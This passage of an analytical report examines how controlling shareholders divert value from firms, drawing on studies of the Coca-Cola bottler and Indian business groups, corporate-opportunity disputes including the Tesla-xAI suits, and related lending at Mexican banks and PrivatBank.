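| Return on assets before depreciation and amortization | 10.6% | 13.8% |
| Intangibles, share of long-term assets | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Tobin's q | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Price-earnings ratio | 38.6 | 22.2 |

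Overpriced syrup would have lowered the gross margin, but the bottler's margin was higher than its peers'. The heavy depreciation, large intangibles and low return on assets fit asset tunneling "in", so Atanasov and colleagues infer that Coca-Cola overcharged for the plants and not for the syrup. The low Tobin's q is also consistent with this, although the difference from peers is statistically significant only for medians (1.1 against 1.5), not averages.

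They estimate that the bottler would have matched its peers' return with about $3.9 billion of assets instead of the $7 billion it recorded, and conclude that it paid close to twice what it should have for the plants. The estimate depends on the profit figure used. Overpaying lowers the bottler's return twice, because it increases recorded assets and also raises amortization, which reduces operating profit. Using profit before depreciation and amortization, the same calculation gives about $5.4 billion of assets, which reduces the apparent overpayment from $3.1 billion to $1.6 billion.

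Cheap syrup from Coca-Cola could explain the bottler's high gross margin, but it does not appear to have made up for high plant prices. The bottler's return on assets already includes any benefit from cheap syrup, and it is still low. Atanasov and colleagues calculate that Coca-Cola would have had to pay the bottler enough to raise the bottler's operating margin to 14.2 percent to justify the plant prices.

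Their comparison group is a more serious weakness. Three of the four peers bottled for Pepsi. If Pepsi overcharged them for syrup, Coca-Cola could have overcharged too and its bottler would still have compared well with them. The peers may also have acquired their territories long before and recorded almost no cost for them, whereas a company that buys franchise rights must record what it paid. The buyer would then show a lower return on assets even if it had paid a fair price. Atanasov and colleagues have no independent valuation of the plants to show whether the price was fair.

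The courts also did not settle whether Coca-Cola had taken value from the bottler. Shareholders sued, claiming that Coca-Cola was abusing the bottler under a 1986 contract. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2007 because the three-year time limit ran from the signing of the contract, not from Coca-Cola's conduct under it in 2004, according to *Court of Chancery Explains Limitations Period*, a note by the law firm Morris James. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal for the same reasons in *International Brotherhood Teamsters v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2008). Under this rule, a controller can rely on a one-sided contract for decades if no one challenges it within three years of signing.

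A company that changes controllers is easier to judge, because outsiders can compare it with its own past. Sardar Biglari, a hedge fund manager, became chief executive of the American restaurant company Steak 'n Shake in 2008 and later renamed it Biglari Holdings. In 2010 its board gave him a yearly bonus of a quarter of any growth in book value above 6 percent, up to $10 million. Before he took over, the company's margins and return on assets were similar to those of 27 other restaurant firms. Under him its operating margin averaged 4.5 percent, compared with 10.5 percent at the other firms, while its gross margin was no worse. Atanasov and colleagues attribute the gap in operating margin to excessive pay. But the comparison starts two years before the bonus plan, so part of the gap may have another cause. One of the three researchers, Bernard Black, was also an expert witness for shareholders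 who sued Biglari over a different transaction and lost.

### Following a good year through an Indian group

A low return can come from diversion, poor management or an accounting quirk, and comparing levels of return cannot fully separate these causes. *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, 2002) looks at changes in profit. When an industry has a good year for reasons that no single firm controls, its firms should all earn more. If some of the extra profit is missing from one firm and turns up in another that the same family controls, tunneling is a likely reason.

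They tested this on India's business groups, sets of separately listed companies under one controlling shareholder, usually a family such as the Tatas or Birlas. Groups contained 28 percent of Indian firms but held 73 percent of all assets, according to slides by Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, *A Comparison of Group and Non-Group Firms in India*. Kalyani Steels, one of the suspicious cases, had put more than two-thirds of its net worth into other companies in its group and earned less than 1 percent on that investment.

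Suppose a family has 50 percent of the cash-flow rights in firm H and 10 percent in firm L. If it moves 100 rupees from L to H, it loses 10 and gains 50. It has no reason to move money the other way. Bertrand and colleagues derive five predictions from this:

- Group firms should gain less from a good year in their own industry than independent firms do.
- The shortfall should be larger where the family's cash-flow rights are low.
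- Group firms should gain when other firms in their group have a good year.
- They should gain more if the good year happens at a firm where the family's rights are low.
- Most of the gain should go to firms where its rights are high.

To find a firm's predicted profit, they multiplied its assets by the average return of all the other firms in its industry that year. They then estimated an equation of this form:

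actual profit = a + b × predicted profit + c × (predicted profit, for group firms only) + controls

The controls include a separate constant for each firm, so the test depends on how each firm's profit changes and ignores fixed differences between firms. The data cover private Indian firms from 1989 to 1999, with about 7,500 yearly observations of group firms and 11,000 of independent ones. Profit is measured before depreciation, interest and tax.

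When predicted profit rose by 1 rupee, independent firms earned 1.05 rupees more and group firms only 0.75. Each extra percentage point of a group firm's shares owned by its directors, Bertrand and colleagues' measure of the family's stake, raised the firm's response by about 0.03 rupees. But directors' shares also raised the response at independent firms, by 0.019 rupees per point against 0.030 in groups after controls for size and age, so something besides tunneling between firms must explain much of the effect of directors' shares.

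Some of the missing money reappeared at other firms in the same group. A group firm gained 0.011 rupees for each extra rupee that the rest of its group was predicted to earn. The average group had about 15 firms, so the gains add up to about 0.165 rupees, or 61 percent of the 0.27 rupees missing from the firm with the good year. (The 0.27 figure comes from a separate calculation on group firms alone.) The rest may have been lost in the process or gone to unlisted family companies that are not in the data. The gains came almost entirely from good years at firms where directors owned relatively little.

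The evidence on the fifth prediction is weak. The firm with the highest directors' stake in each group gained 0.020 rupees for each extra rupee in the rest of the group, while the others gained 0.012. This difference could be due to chance. When Bertrand and colleagues compared the top third of firms with the rest, the top third gained slightly less.

Bertrand and colleagues doubt that firms in a group were sharing money to insure each other against bad years. They argue that insurance should move money in both directions, but they found it moving out of firms where the family had a small stake. They also found that firms where the family had a large stake did not have more cash, which they would need if they were the natural insurers.

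They then asked which part of profit the money was missing from. Operating profit, which they define as sales less materials, energy and wages, responded to a good year at least as strongly in group firms as in independent ones (1.22 against 1.17). The difference was in the rest of profit, which they call non-operating profit. When the industry did well, it fell by 0.48 rupees in group firms and by 0.10 in independent firms. Indian groups appear to have diverted money through items such as bad-debt write-offs, interest and one-time charges. The researchers conclude that the groups did not rely much on transfer pricing of the kind alleged at Marcilli, or on cheap sales like Gazprom's.

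### The re-examination

Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, reach the opposite conclusion using a later version of the same database. They point out that the earlier version had dropped companies that failed or stopped reporting. The later version restores those companies and has over 47,000 observations for the same years.

Siegel and Choudhury's main statistical objection is that the original estimate was less certain than it appeared. The data contain up to eleven observations of each firm, and a firm that does unusually badly one year often does so the next, so treating those years as independent evidence makes an estimate look more precise than it is. Profits in rupees also vary far more at large firms than at small ones. Siegel and Choudhury can reproduce the shortfall in group firms if they ignore both problems, but it is no longer statistically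 significant when they allow for them. They note that Bertrand and Mullainathan had themselves criticized other economists in 2002 for treating repeated observations as independent. The shortfall may still exist, but these data cannot rule out that it is zero.

They also offer an innocent reason for any shortfall. On average, group firms manufacture more of what they sell than independent firms, which more often resell finished goods. To sell more in a good year, a manufacturer has to spend more on power, repairs and advertising, so less of the extra revenue becomes profit. The group firms paid about two-thirds more excise tax as a share of sales, which fits this account. When Siegel and Choudhury ran a fuller version of the test, the group shortfall reappeared, but it disappeared again once they added energy costs back to profit.

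Energy costs cannot easily explain the original result, though, because Bertrand and colleagues had already subtracted them from operating profit and found no shortfall there. Advertising, repairs and general overhead are a better candidate, because the study left them in the non-operating remainder. That remainder averaged minus 18.6 percent of assets at group firms, far too large a loss to consist only of write-offs and one-time charges. Some of what looked like hidden transfers may therefore have been ordinary spending.

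Siegel and Choudhury illustrate their argument with two coal companies in West Bengal, Gujarat NRE Coke and Himadri Chemicals. Gujarat NRE was independent, and Himadri belonged to a business group. In 2004, Gujarat NRE's profit was 47 percent of sales and Himadri's was 4 percent. Himadri made a wider range of products and spent 7 percent of sales on energy, while Gujarat NRE spent almost nothing on it, but energy accounts for only a small part of the difference in profit.

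The higher operating costs of group firms also do not explain why one firm's profit should rise when another firm in its group has a good year, particularly when the family owns little of that other firm. The dispute over this question is about the ownership data. Bertrand and colleagues had figures for about 60 percent of firms, and those figures covered only direct stakes. If a family owns 10 percent of each of firms A and B, and B owns 40 percent of A, the family's real stake in A is 14 percent. They argue that such errors would make tunneling harder to find, which is true if the errors are random. Siegel and Choudhury say that many firms disclosed their ownership only when they chose to. If so, the missing firms may differ from the others, and the bias could go either way. They reran the regressions on a surviving copy of the ownership data and got materially different results.

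*A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (2010), an earlier summary published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, went further and credited Indian groups with good corporate governance on average. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because failing to detect a shortfall doesn't show that minority shareholders got their due. A firm can pay its excise tax in full and still lend cheaply to the family's other companies.

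In a later study, which Siegel and Choudhury cite, Dharmapala and Khanna (2008) examined the effect of India's governance reforms after 1999 and found no significant group effect. They suggested that the reforms might have constrained the groups, but the result would look the same if there had been little tunneling to begin with.

Even with perfect ownership records, the test would miss some tunneling, since it detects diversion only if the amount taken rises and falls with the firm's profits. It would not detect a family that charged a firm the same inflated rent every year, because the separate constant for each firm absorbs any loss that stays the same.

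## Peronnet, Hyundai Glovis and the Tesla–xAI suit: business opportunities moved to the controller's own firm

Outsiders can compare an inflated rent with what other tenants pay, but they have no such comparison when a controller takes a business opportunity that the firm could have had. A corporate opportunity is a chance to make a profitable investment or win a contract that comes to a firm, or that fits its business so closely that the people who run the firm ought to offer it the chance first. If the controller pursues the opportunity through another company of his own, the firm's accounts show no loss, because the firm sold nothing, paid nothing and never owned the opportunity.

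A controller who owns 30 percent of a firm can gain by moving an investment opportunity to a company he owns outright, even if that company would earn much less from it. Suppose the firm would gain 100 from the investment and his own company only 40. He would prefer the 40 to his 30 percent share of the 100. The other shareholders would lose 70 and he would gain 10, a combined loss of 60.

To prove such a loss, a shareholder has to show that the firm knew of the opportunity, could have paid for it and would have wanted it. The controller can usually offer a reason why the firm would not have taken it, and he also had the power to make the firm turn it down.

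### Peronnet's warehouse and Barro's contract

The Peronnet family controlled SARL Peronnet, a French company in which another company, SAICO, was a minority shareholder. The family set up a new company, SCI, owned only by family members. SCI bought land, borrowed money to build a warehouse and leased the warehouse to SARL Peronnet, whose rent repaid the loan. SAICO sued the family's directors, arguing that the chance to build the warehouse had belonged to SARL Peronnet.

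Johnson and colleagues report that the court rejected the claim. It held that paying SCI for storage was not against the company's interest, since SARL Peronnet's sales grew during the period, and that SAICO had benefited from this growth. The family had therefore not acted solely to benefit itself, and the arrangement had a legitimate business purpose, which was enough under French law. The court did not ask whether the rent was fair, or whether setting up SCI was fair to SAICO.

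On both grounds, the court compared SAICO's position with what it was before the warehouse existed. SAICO was comparing it with what it would have been if SARL Peronnet had built the warehouse itself. The company would presumably have sold just as much from it.

A made-up example shows how much the two comparisons can differ. Suppose the family owns 70 percent of the firm and minority shareholders own 30 percent. A warehouse costs 1,000 to build and would rent for 80 a year on the market. If investors want a 5 percent return and the rent lasts forever, the finished warehouse is worth 1,600, so whoever builds it gains 600. The table compares each outcome with renting a similar warehouse from an unrelated landlord at 80 a year.

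| | The firm builds | The family builds and charges 80 | The family builds and charges 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain | 600 | 0 | –400 |
| Gain of the family's property company | – | 600 | 1,000 |
| Family's total, with 70% of the firm's gain | 420 | 600 | 720 |
| Minority's 30% of the firm's gain | 180 | 0 | –120 |

A court that checked only the rent would object to the arrangement in the last column and make the family repay the 400 overcharge. The minority would then be back at zero, 180 less than they would have had if the firm had built the warehouse.

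The loss of 180 depends on the warehouse being worth more than it cost. If its value equaled its cost, the family would take nothing by owning the building and charging a fair rent. Johnson and colleagues give no figures for the rent or the cost, so SAICO may have lost a lot or very little.

They expect that American and British courts would have been very suspicious of the family unless it showed that it had copied an arm's-length deal by getting an independent valuation of the lease, approval from independent directors, or both. In the example, a valuation prevents a rent of 100 but lets the family keep the whole 600. Independent directors protect the minority's 180 only if they can decide that the firm should build the warehouse itself.

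The family could have offered SAICO a proportional stake in SCI even if it had good reasons for using a separate property company, such as keeping the building out of reach of the trading company's creditors.

The minority shareholders of Barro, a Belgian company, alleged that its French controlling shareholder, Flambo, had diverted an important contract with Rank Xerox from Barro to itself. They also said that Flambo had withdrawn a substantial sum from Barro's accounts without repaying it and had made Barro buy all the shares in a new Flambo issue. The Belgian court held that a subsidiary could support its parent as long as the subsidiary was in no danger of bankruptcy. It barred further transfers unless a court reviewed them, but ordered no compensation for the earlier ones.

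The profit from an existing contract is easier to estimate than the profit from an unbuilt warehouse, because the contract already has a customer and a price. This did not help Barro's minority shareholders, because the court based its decision on the interest of the group as a whole, as the Italian court had done in Marcilli's dispute over transfer pricing.

### Hyundai Glovis and the group's freight

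The family that controls the Hyundai Motor group owned Hyundai Glovis, a Korean logistics company, and the group's firms gave it their business. A carmaker has to move parts to its factories and finished cars to its customers, so a logistics company that can count on that work has secure revenue from the start. The carmaker's shareholders provide this advantage, but the logistics company's owners receive the profit.

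A controlling family can make a large gain on a small investment even if its own company charges market prices. Suppose a carmaker spends 1,000 a year on transport, and the family owns 10 percent of the carmaker. The family puts 200 into a transport company, which does all this work at market prices and earns 50 a year. If investors want a 10 percent return, the transport company is worth 500, so the family has gained 300. If the carmaker had set up the company itself, the family would have gained only 30 through its shares, and the other shareholders would have gained 270.

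A market price is also harder to define for transport than for a warehouse. A customer spending 1,000 a year can make carriers compete and might get a 5 percent discount. If the family's company charges the ordinary price, the carmaker gives up 50 a year, which in this example is the transport company's entire profit. A judge could call the missing discount an overcharge, or decide that the price was normal and the family had merely taken an opportunity.

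A group has good reason to keep such work in-house. A carrier that serves one carmaker can plan around its factories, while an independent carrier might hesitate to buy equipment that suits only one customer. But this doesn't explain why the family should own the logistics company instead of the carmaker, unless the carmaker was short of money.

### Tesla and xAI

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the American electric carmaker Tesla, also founded xAI, an artificial intelligence company. In June 2024 two groups of Tesla shareholders sued him over xAI in Delaware, where Tesla was then incorporated. Their suits were derivative, meaning that they sued on Tesla's behalf and any damages would go to the company. Another suit, filed a few weeks earlier, accused Musk of selling Tesla shares on inside information.

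The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) summarizes the claims of two groups of shareholders. A Rhode Island public pension fund alleges that Musk took a corporate opportunity from Tesla by founding and investing in xAI, and misappropriated Tesla's assets by hiring its employees to work for xAI and for Twitter, which he had bought. A Cleveland pension fund and two individuals make similar claims about xAI and its staff. They also allege that he diverted microchips from Tesla to Twitter and xAI, and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's software and hardware. Both groups accuse Tesla's directors of failing to oversee him. No court has decided whether any of these allegations are true.

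If they are true, Tesla's losses would be of several kinds:

- **Staff.** Tesla does not own its engineers, who can resign when they like. If its own chief executive recruited them for another company, Tesla would lose the cost of replacing them and whatever their work was worth beyond their pay.
- **Chips.** When chips are scarce, the main loss may be time. xAI could pay Tesla the full price for them, and Tesla would still have to wait for replacements.
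- **Data.** Tesla would still have its data after xAI had used it. It would lose the advantage of being the only user, and any fee it could have charged.
- **The business itself.** A judge would have to decide whether Tesla would have built something like xAI and how much it would have been worth to Tesla.

The defendants could argue that Tesla was never in xAI's line of business. The court describes Tesla as a maker of electric vehicles, solar equipment and batteries, while xAI is best known for a chatbot. The shareholders would have to show that Tesla's work on AI, such as its driving software, was close enough to xAI's to make xAI a natural project for Tesla.

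The court did not decide that question. The defendants asked it to dismiss the suits, arguing that it lacked jurisdiction, that the cases belonged in Texas, and that the shareholders had no right to sue without first asking Tesla's board to do so. A company's directors normally decide whether it sues. Shareholders who want to bypass them must show that the directors are too compromised to decide fairly.

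The judge, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David, ruled only on the Texas argument. In April 2024 Tesla had announced a plan to move its legal home to Texas and adopt a bylaw requiring derivative suits to go to courts there. The Cleveland group sued on 13 June, and later that day holders of 63 percent of the shares approved both proposals. David dismissed all three suits on 13 April 2026. She held that shareholders have no permanent right to sue in a particular court, because they buy their shares knowing the bylaws can change. The timing also helped the defendants, since the bylaw took effect before they had appeared in court and before any meaningful litigation.

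The shareholders objected that Texas rules would be less favorable to them and that misleading statements had persuaded investors to approve the move. David refused to weigh one state's law against another's. She also held that the shareholders could not avoid the bylaw by challenging the move as a whole, because they did not claim that Tesla had misled anyone about where they would have to file future suits.

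Tesla accepts that Delaware law will still govern the merits of claims that arose before the move, but shareholders may find it harder to get those claims heard. Texas now lets companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3 percent for anyone bringing a derivative suit, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026). In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3 percent stake would be worth $30 billion. A federal court in Texas has used such a rule to dismiss a suit by a Southwest Airlines investor with 100 shares, even though he owned them before the airline adopted the rule.

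The investors appealed on 13 May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk*, 2026). In September they were still asking the Delaware Supreme Court to keep the suits in the state (Corso, *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State*, 2026). More than two years after the investors sued, the parties are still disputing which court should hear the suits. The Coca-Cola bottler's shareholders also lost without a ruling on whether the controller had treated the company fairly, in their case because they had sued too late.

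The courts also have not settled whether Musk legally controls Tesla. In a separate case over his 2018 pay, the Court of Chancery found that he did, partly because of his power in the boardroom, although he had only 21.9 percent of the votes. The Delaware Supreme Court overturned the remedy in December 2025 without deciding whether he had control, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Total Rescission Of Musk Pay*. The xAI claims do not depend on that question, because a director and chief executive owes the company a duty of loyalty whatever his stake.

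### Tunneling without self-dealing

Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *The Agency Costs of Controlling Shareholders*, argue that scholars and lawmakers have focused too narrowly on self-dealing. Bebchuk and Hamdani use the term for transactions between a company and its controller or his other businesses, and between the controller and the other shareholders. Many countries require disclosure or special approval of these transactions, and economists have scored 72 countries on the quality of such rules. The legal scholars Ronald Gilson and Alan Schwartz hold that countries with good rules and expert courts don't need to restrict pyramids or shares with extra votes.

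Bebchuk and Hamdani reply that a controller with other businesses can take value without any self-dealing, which they call indirect tunneling. Bebchuk and Hamdani describe three ways of doing it:

- The firm can deal with outsiders who seem unconnected to the controller. It might, for example, give its banking business to a bank that then lends cheaply to his private company.
- It can make an investment that benefits his other companies, such as buying a newspaper that covers them favorably.
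- He can take the firm's business opportunities for himself.

In all three cases, the danger comes both from the controller's other holdings, especially in related industries, and from the gap between his votes and his cash-flow rights. Bebchuk and Hamdani also think lawmakers could not eliminate indirect tunneling without overly intrusive and costly rules. A court that reviewed every opportunity a firm passed up would in effect be running the firm.

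Peronnet and Hyundai Glovis fit this argument only in part, because each involved contracts between the controlled firm and the family's company. A self-dealing rule gives a judge a reason to examine the warehouse lease or the freight rates. In the warehouse example, a rent of 100 leaves the minority 300 worse off than if the firm had built the warehouse itself, and a fair-rent rule recovers 120 of that. Such a rule recovers neither the remaining 180 nor the profit on freight that the family's company carries at market rates.

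The claim about the founding of xAI is a better fit, since Musk could found the company without Tesla signing anything. Self-dealing rules would cover any contract between Tesla and xAI, and perhaps a direct transfer of chips or data, but not his decision to start the company outside Tesla.

Beyond those rules, the law still imposes a duty of loyalty, which forbids insiders to profit at the company's expense. Johnson and colleagues quote a description of it as a "residual concept" that can cover situations nobody foresaw. The Tesla shareholders are relying on this duty, but it helps them only if they can get a judge to decide what the company would have done with the opportunity. The weakness that Bebchuk and Hamdani identify is therefore partly a problem of proof and access to a court.

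They propose requiring insiders to disclose their other significant businesses, or limiting the size of business groups. Disclosure would have added little at Tesla, because Musk founded xAI publicly, but it could help investors in less prominent companies judge the risk before they buy shares. Limiting a controller's other holdings would address the conflict directly. According to ClubAlfa's *Tesla, Musk, and the Delaware Courts*, an article on a motoring website, the shareholders want a similar remedy in Musk's case, an order that he give up his stake in xAI. But a general limit would also stop controllers from starting businesses that their firms would never have pursued, which cost the minority nothing.

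## Mexican banks and PrivatBank: loans to the owners' other firms

A controller who borrows from his firm can gain from a low interest rate and from the option not to repay, as with the 3 percent loan described earlier. When the borrower is another of his businesses, it may also pledge little or no collateral (property a lender can seize if the borrower fails to pay), and he decides whether the lending firm sues for the debt. The lending firm's accounts may show nothing wrong for years because they record the loan as an asset worth the full amount lent.

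### Barro and its parent's debts

Johnson and colleagues report that the minority shareholders of Barro, the Belgian company, complained about more than the diverted contract and the withdrawn cash. They also said that Barro's parent, Flambo, used Barro's utilities without paying and tried to pledge all of Barro as collateral for Flambo's own debt.

A pledge moves no money when the company signs it. Suppose Flambo borrows 500, and the lender charges 6 percent instead of 9 because it could seize Barro if Flambo failed. Flambo saves 15 a year. Barro gets nothing for carrying the risk, although a bank would charge a fee for the same guarantee. If Flambo fails, Barro's minority shareholders can lose their whole investment because of a loan Barro didn't take out.

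Belgium had no statute on dealings between companies in a group, so the court relied on the business judgment rule when it let Barro support its parent short of bankruptcy. This rule normally gives directors the benefit of the doubt when they have no conflict of interest, but Flambo had one.

The bankruptcy limit protects creditors much better than minority shareholders. If a company has assets of 1,000 and debts of 200, its parent could withdraw almost 800 before the company became insolvent, and minority shareholders with 30 percent would lose almost 240. The limit also works poorly for pledges, because a subsidiary can be financially sound when it pledges its assets for its parent's debt and still lose everything when the parent fails.

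### When a bank's owner repays his own bank

A bank can lend its controlling shareholder far more than a manufacturer can lend its own, because most of the money a bank lends comes from depositors. In *Related Lending*, La Porta, López-de-Silanes and Zamarripa (2002) use a simple model to examine whether the shareholder's other firm repays such a loan. In their model, the firm can avoid repaying, but he then loses his shares in the bank. He therefore compares the debt with what his shares would be worth if the firm repaid.

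Suppose a bank has 100 from its shareholders and 900 from depositors, whom it will owe 945 at the end of the year. Its controlling shareholder owns 40 percent of the bank. The bank lends 50 to a firm he owns outright and 950 to other borrowers, all at 10 percent.

| | Good year | Poor year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other borrowers pay back | 1,045 | 930 | 850 |
| The controller's firm owes | 55 | 55 | 55 |
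| Left for the bank's shareholders if his firm repays | 155 | 40 | 0 |
| His 40 percent of that | 62 | 16 | 0 |
| Does his firm repay? | Yes | No | No |
| Loss to depositors or their insurer | 0 | 15 | 95 |

In the poor year, the bank would survive if the owner's firm repaid its loan. But repaying would cost him 55 and preserve bank shares worth 16, so he lets the bank fail. La Porta and colleagues show that he always does this when he owns a larger share of the firm than of the bank and the bank's other loans do not bring in enough to repay its depositors. Part of his repayment would then cover that shortfall, and he would get back only a fraction of the rest through his bank shares.

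If the owner's firm had pledged a warehouse worth 60 as collateral, he would gain nothing by refusing to pay, because the bank could seize it. The freedom not to repay can be worth much more than a low interest rate. If a crisis comes one year in five, not having to repay 55 is worth 11 a year on average, while a rate 4 points below the market saves his firm only 2.

The model also gives the amount he borrows. He keeps lending to himself until, for the last unit lent,

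his share of the borrower × what reaches the borrower = his share of the bank × (expected return on an ordinary loan − expected return on a loan to himself) + his share of the borrower × expected repayment

The borrower receives less than the full loan because arranging a loan that the bank can't recover costs something. When a bad year becomes more likely, the owner expects to repay less often, so he should borrow more as the bank gets into trouble. Owners gain from ruining a bank when they can take out more than their shares in it are worth. La Porta and colleagues call this explanation of related lending the looting view.

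They contrast it with the "information view". A banker knows his own companies well, often sits on their boards and can stop a bad project early, so he may be able to lend to them safely at a low rate. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux suggested that early New England banks may have taken less risk by lending to insiders than to strangers. Under both views, banks would lend heavily to their owners' firms on easy terms, but under the simplest version of the information view, these loans would also perform better than others.

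### Mexico after the 1994 devaluation

Mexico nationalized its commercial banks in 1982 and had sold them all back to private owners by 1992. The buyers were mostly families who already controlled industrial companies. The law limited each person to 5 percent of a bank, or 10 percent with permission, but families and their associates could together hold a controlling stake. At Banco Serfin, the third-largest bank, the chairman owned 8 percent of the capital and the other directors and officers owned 33.6 percent. Related parties received 12 of the bank's 20 largest loans to the private sector.

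In December 1994 Mexico devalued the peso, and a severe recession followed. La Porta and colleagues collected data on 17 banks that held 93 percent of the banking system's assets. They defined related borrowers as a bank's shareholders, directors and officers, the families of these people, firms where any of them were directors or officers, and firms in which the bank held shares. Related borrowers owed 20 percent of the money outstanding on each bank's 300 largest loans at the end of 1995. The researchers then drew a random sample of about 90 borrowers per bank, half of them related where possible, and followed their loans until the end of 1999.

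| | Related borrowers | Unrelated borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Average interest rate after inflation, floating-rate peso loans | 6.75% | 9.56% |
| Loans with collateral | 53% | 84% |
| Average collateral, as a multiple of the loan | 1.19 | 2.89 |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 66% | 37% |
| Average share recovered on bad loans | 27.2% | 46.2% |

After allowing for the borrower's size, profits and debts, the gap in interest rates was 4.15 percentage points. Related borrowers were also 33 to 35 percent (apparently percentage points) more likely to default.

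If bad loans include those the bank restructured at a loss, 70 percent of related loans went bad, against 39 percent of the others. Given the recovery rates, banks got back roughly 49 percent of what they lent to related parties and 79 percent of what they lent to others. Yet they charged related borrowers less, when a lender guarding its own money would have charged them more.

La Porta and colleagues argue that a rare disaster does not explain the defaults by related borrowers. Under that explanation, these borrowers might be the safest customers in ordinary times and ordinary recessions, but suffer more in a rare disaster because they lose the bank they depend on. La Porta and colleagues note that devaluations were not rare in Mexico, which had six of at least 20 percent in real terms between 1970 and 1995. Related borrowers who got their first loan after the 1994 devaluation, when the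 banks already knew about it, also defaulted about as often as earlier ones (74.5 percent, compared with 78.9 percent).

The timing of the loans is harder to explain innocently. In the banks that later failed or had to be rescued, related parties had 14 percent of the large loans in 1993 and about 27 percent when the owners lost control. Nearly all of that increase came in the final year. In the banks that survived, the share rose only from 10 to 13 percent. The model predicts this pattern, because an owner has less to lose by defaulting as his bank shares fall in value. Some of the increase could also come from other large borrowers paying off their loans or leaving, which raises the related share.

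The model also predicts that a controller will give the best terms to the firms in which he owns the largest stakes. La Porta and colleagues had almost no ownership data, so they compared related firms listed on the stock market with related individuals and private companies, in which a controller probably holds a larger stake. The individuals and private companies paid lower interest rates and posted less collateral, yet they defaulted more often and the banks recovered less from them. If the bankers had been using inside knowledge to make better loans, they would have had little reason to give the best terms to their riskiest related borrowers.

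Many of the defaulters also seem to have stayed in business. Fourteen of the related borrowers that defaulted were listed companies, and only one listed industrial firm went bankrupt. The courts agreed to that bankruptcy because the firm had no known address. Some of the collateral for related loans consisted of unbuilt buildings and aircraft that could not fly.

Counting only large loans, related parties had borrowed an average of $1.50 from a bank for each dollar the winning bidder had paid for control of it, and the median was $0.72. These figures would miss loans to front men and loans that banks made to each other's owners, which some audits uncovered. La Porta and colleagues found eight borrowers with ties to other banks, and counting them as related made little difference.

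### Mexico before 1913

La Porta and colleagues concluded in their 2002 draft that related lending is a form of looting, but in the version published the following year they limited the claim to "some important settings". Mexican banking from 1888 to 1913 gives a reason for that caution. Banks then also lent widely to their own directors' circles, but Maurer and Haber (2007) argue in *Related Lending and Economic Performance* that neither looting nor bad allocation of credit has to follow. Bankers often lend to people they know because information about strangers is expensive and contracts are hard to enforce. Whether they loot the bank depends on other institutions, particularly those that give people a reason to monitor directors.

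Few people in 1990s Mexico had a reason to monitor how banks lent. When the government privatized the banks, it set up an insurance fund that guaranteed all deposits equally, so depositors could ignore what a bank did with their money. Mexico had no such fund before 1913. Rapid credit growth also overwhelmed bank supervisors. A bank's board had to approve larger related loans, but directors could still vote on loans to themselves.

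Whether the controller's firm repays also depends on how much the owners have at risk. Suppose the shareholders in the earlier example had put in 400 and depositors only 600. Even in the crisis, 275 would be left for shareholders if the controller's firm repaid. His 40 percent would be worth 110, twice the debt, so his firm would pay. The record of the surviving banks of the 1990s is consistent with this. Their owners still had valuable shares to lose, and the banks' related lending stayed at around 13 percent from 1994 to 2000.

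The results from the two periods are therefore compatible. Lending to the owners' firms is dangerous when the owners have little of their own money in the bank and nobody else has much reason to watch them.

### PrivatBank

PrivatBank was Ukraine's largest bank, and two of its founders, Ihor Kolomoisky and Gennadiy Bogolyubov, together held a controlling stake. The state took it over in December 2016, when it had a capital shortfall of more than $5.5 billion, according to RFE/RL. The National Bank of Ukraine, the country's central bank, then hired the investigation firm Kroll. According to the central bank's summary, Kroll found that more than 95 percent of PrivatBank's corporate lending before the takeover had gone to parties related to the former shareholders and their affiliates. By late 2016, loans to 36 such borrowers made up three-quarters of the loan book. Kolomoisky called the findings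 "nonsense".

Kroll concluded that the fraud at PrivatBank had lasted at least ten years. The National Bank of Ukraine's *Fraud identified in PJSC CB “PRIVATBANK” for the period before nationalisation* (2018) describes how the bank attracted deposits with new products that made it look like a real bank. Its employees compared it to a vacuum cleaner. The bank then lent money to its owners' companies and used new loans to repay old ones.

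Suppose such a bank lends 100 to company A at 10 percent, and the money goes abroad. A year later it lends 110 to company B, which pays off A's debt. The accounts now show that A repaid its loan with 10 in interest and that B owes 110, but no money has come back. If the bank repeats this every year, the debt grows to 259 on paper after ten years, although the owners took out only 100. Some of the $5.5 billion that Kroll counted as lost may therefore be interest on money that the owners had taken out years earlier.

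PrivatBank, by then state-owned, sued Kolomoisky, Boholyubov and six companies in London in December 2017 over loans made in 2013 and 2014. The borrowers were companies that had signed contracts to buy goods and paid in advance. The six companies it sued had received advance payments and not returned them. The bank said that the suppliers never delivered anything, according to Bulin's *London court rejects Kolomoisky and Boholyubovʼs appeal*. Bulin counts 50 borrowers, 47 of them Ukrainian and three Cypriot, while ZN.UA's *How Kolomoiskyi and Boholiubov Lost in the High Court of London* counts 46 borrowers and 270 loans.

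On 30 July 2025 Mr Justice Trower ruled for the bank. Hogan Lovells, the law firm that acted for it, quotes his finding that the scheme worked through "artificial and sham transactions which had no intrinsic commercial purposes". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *JSC Commercial Bank Privatbank (Respondent/Claimant) v Bogolyubov and others (Applicants/Defendants)* (2026) reports that he also found that the collateral was a sham and that the bank suffered its loss as soon as it paid out each loan. The Mexican model, in which the owner repays in good years, does not describe such loans well, because PrivatBank's loss did not depend on what happened to the economy.

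The owners denied knowing of the scheme and argued that the borrowers had repaid almost all the loans. The UK Supreme Court's *Bogolyubov (Appellant) v JSC Commercial Bank Privatbank and another (Respondents)* (2026) explains their argument that money from later frauds had paid off the earlier ones, so the bank had suffered no loss on the loans it was suing over. By that reasoning, the bank in the example above could not sue over A's loan because B's loan had repaid it. Trower held that under Ukrainian law such repayments did not cancel the loss. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision on 22 May 2026, and on 29 October the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

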